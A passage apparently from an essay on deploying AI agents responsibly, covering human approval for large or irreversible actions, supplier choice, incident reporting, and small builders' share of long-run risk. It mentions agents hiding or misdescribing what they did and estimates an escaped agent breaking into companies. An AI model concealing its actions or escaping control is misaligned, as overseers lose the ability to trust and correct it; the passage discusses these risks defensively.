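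Having a person approve every action is expensive. Checking all 20,000 monthly replies in the previous section's invented shop cost $16,000. If only 2 per cent of the actions are large or irreversible, approving those 400 at two minutes each takes about 13 hours and costs $320. The reviewer is also more likely to read 400 requests than 20,000. Sorting the actions correctly is the difficult part. Ordinary software should do this by amount and type, because an agent that misjudges a refund may also misjudge whether the refund needs approval.

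Choosing a supplier is hard because few companies publish a safety evaluation of their agents. A team can still run its own test conversations on two or three models. It can also ask each supplier how much notice it gives before changing a model, whether there is somewhere to report misconduct, and what it did after its last incident. If the safer model is worse at the job, a builder who chooses it accepts worse results for as long as it is in use.

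Incident reporting takes little effort and is easy to neglect. A useful report includes the model's version, its instructions and tools, what it did, and whether it misdescribed what it had done. Misdescription matters most to people who worry about loss of control, because developers see plenty of careless mistakes but may rarely hear about concealment in ordinary use. A report is only possible if somebody kept the logs, and the team must remove customers' personal data before sending it. A company may also fear that a report will become evidence against it, so lawyers will want to review reports first, and some will never be sent.

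A team should also write down the name of one person responsible for each risk. That person needs the authority to disconnect a tool, or the team will end up in the same position as the IBM team. Choosing the names takes an afternoon, and people will probably argue about them.

### Whether one team's choices matter

A sceptical builder might accept all this for the sake of the product and still deny that it has anything to do with extinction. One shop's refund cap won't slow down AI research, and if the shop moves its £4,800 a year to a more careful developer, the loss will be too small to affect the old one.

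Most measures that most builders can take would do little on their own to contain an escaped agent. Suppose one tries to break into 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of having left it a way in. It will almost certainly get into at least one. If every company halved that chance, the agent would get into about five companies instead of ten, but the chance of it getting into at least one would still be more than 99 per cent. Better security at thousands of firms would limit the damage and perhaps allow more time to respond, but it wouldn't contain an agent that kept trying, and one firm's contribution would be too small to measure.

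Model developers make a similar argument when they say that waiting on their own achieves nothing because their rivals will carry on, but it is less convincing from them. If one of the three companies behind most agents holds back a model, it affects a large part of the market, whereas one shop among many thousands has almost no effect. Responsibility for long-run risk should therefore rise steeply with an organisation's influence, which is broadly consistent with the panel's ratings.

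Incident reports are the main exception for small builders, because a report's value doesn't depend on the size of the customer who sends it. A developer would be just as interested in a clear record of an agent hiding what it did if it came from a furniture shop as if it came from a bank. Most shops will never have such a case, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Some builders also have far more influence than a shop. Cloud companies such as Railway decide whether an agent can delete a customer's backups without a person's approval, and one change to that rule protects every customer. A company that sells coding agents to AI laboratories helps determine how much of the research people still check. Large buyers can refuse to sign a contract until a developer publishes its tests. Although these companies build products, they share some responsibility for long-run risk.

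The furniture retailer doesn't need a view on extinction to justify narrow permissions and approval for large refunds, because these pay for themselves by preventing ordinary losses. Helping with long-run risk as well takes a few hours of staff time when something strange happens, and perhaps means paying slightly more for a model.
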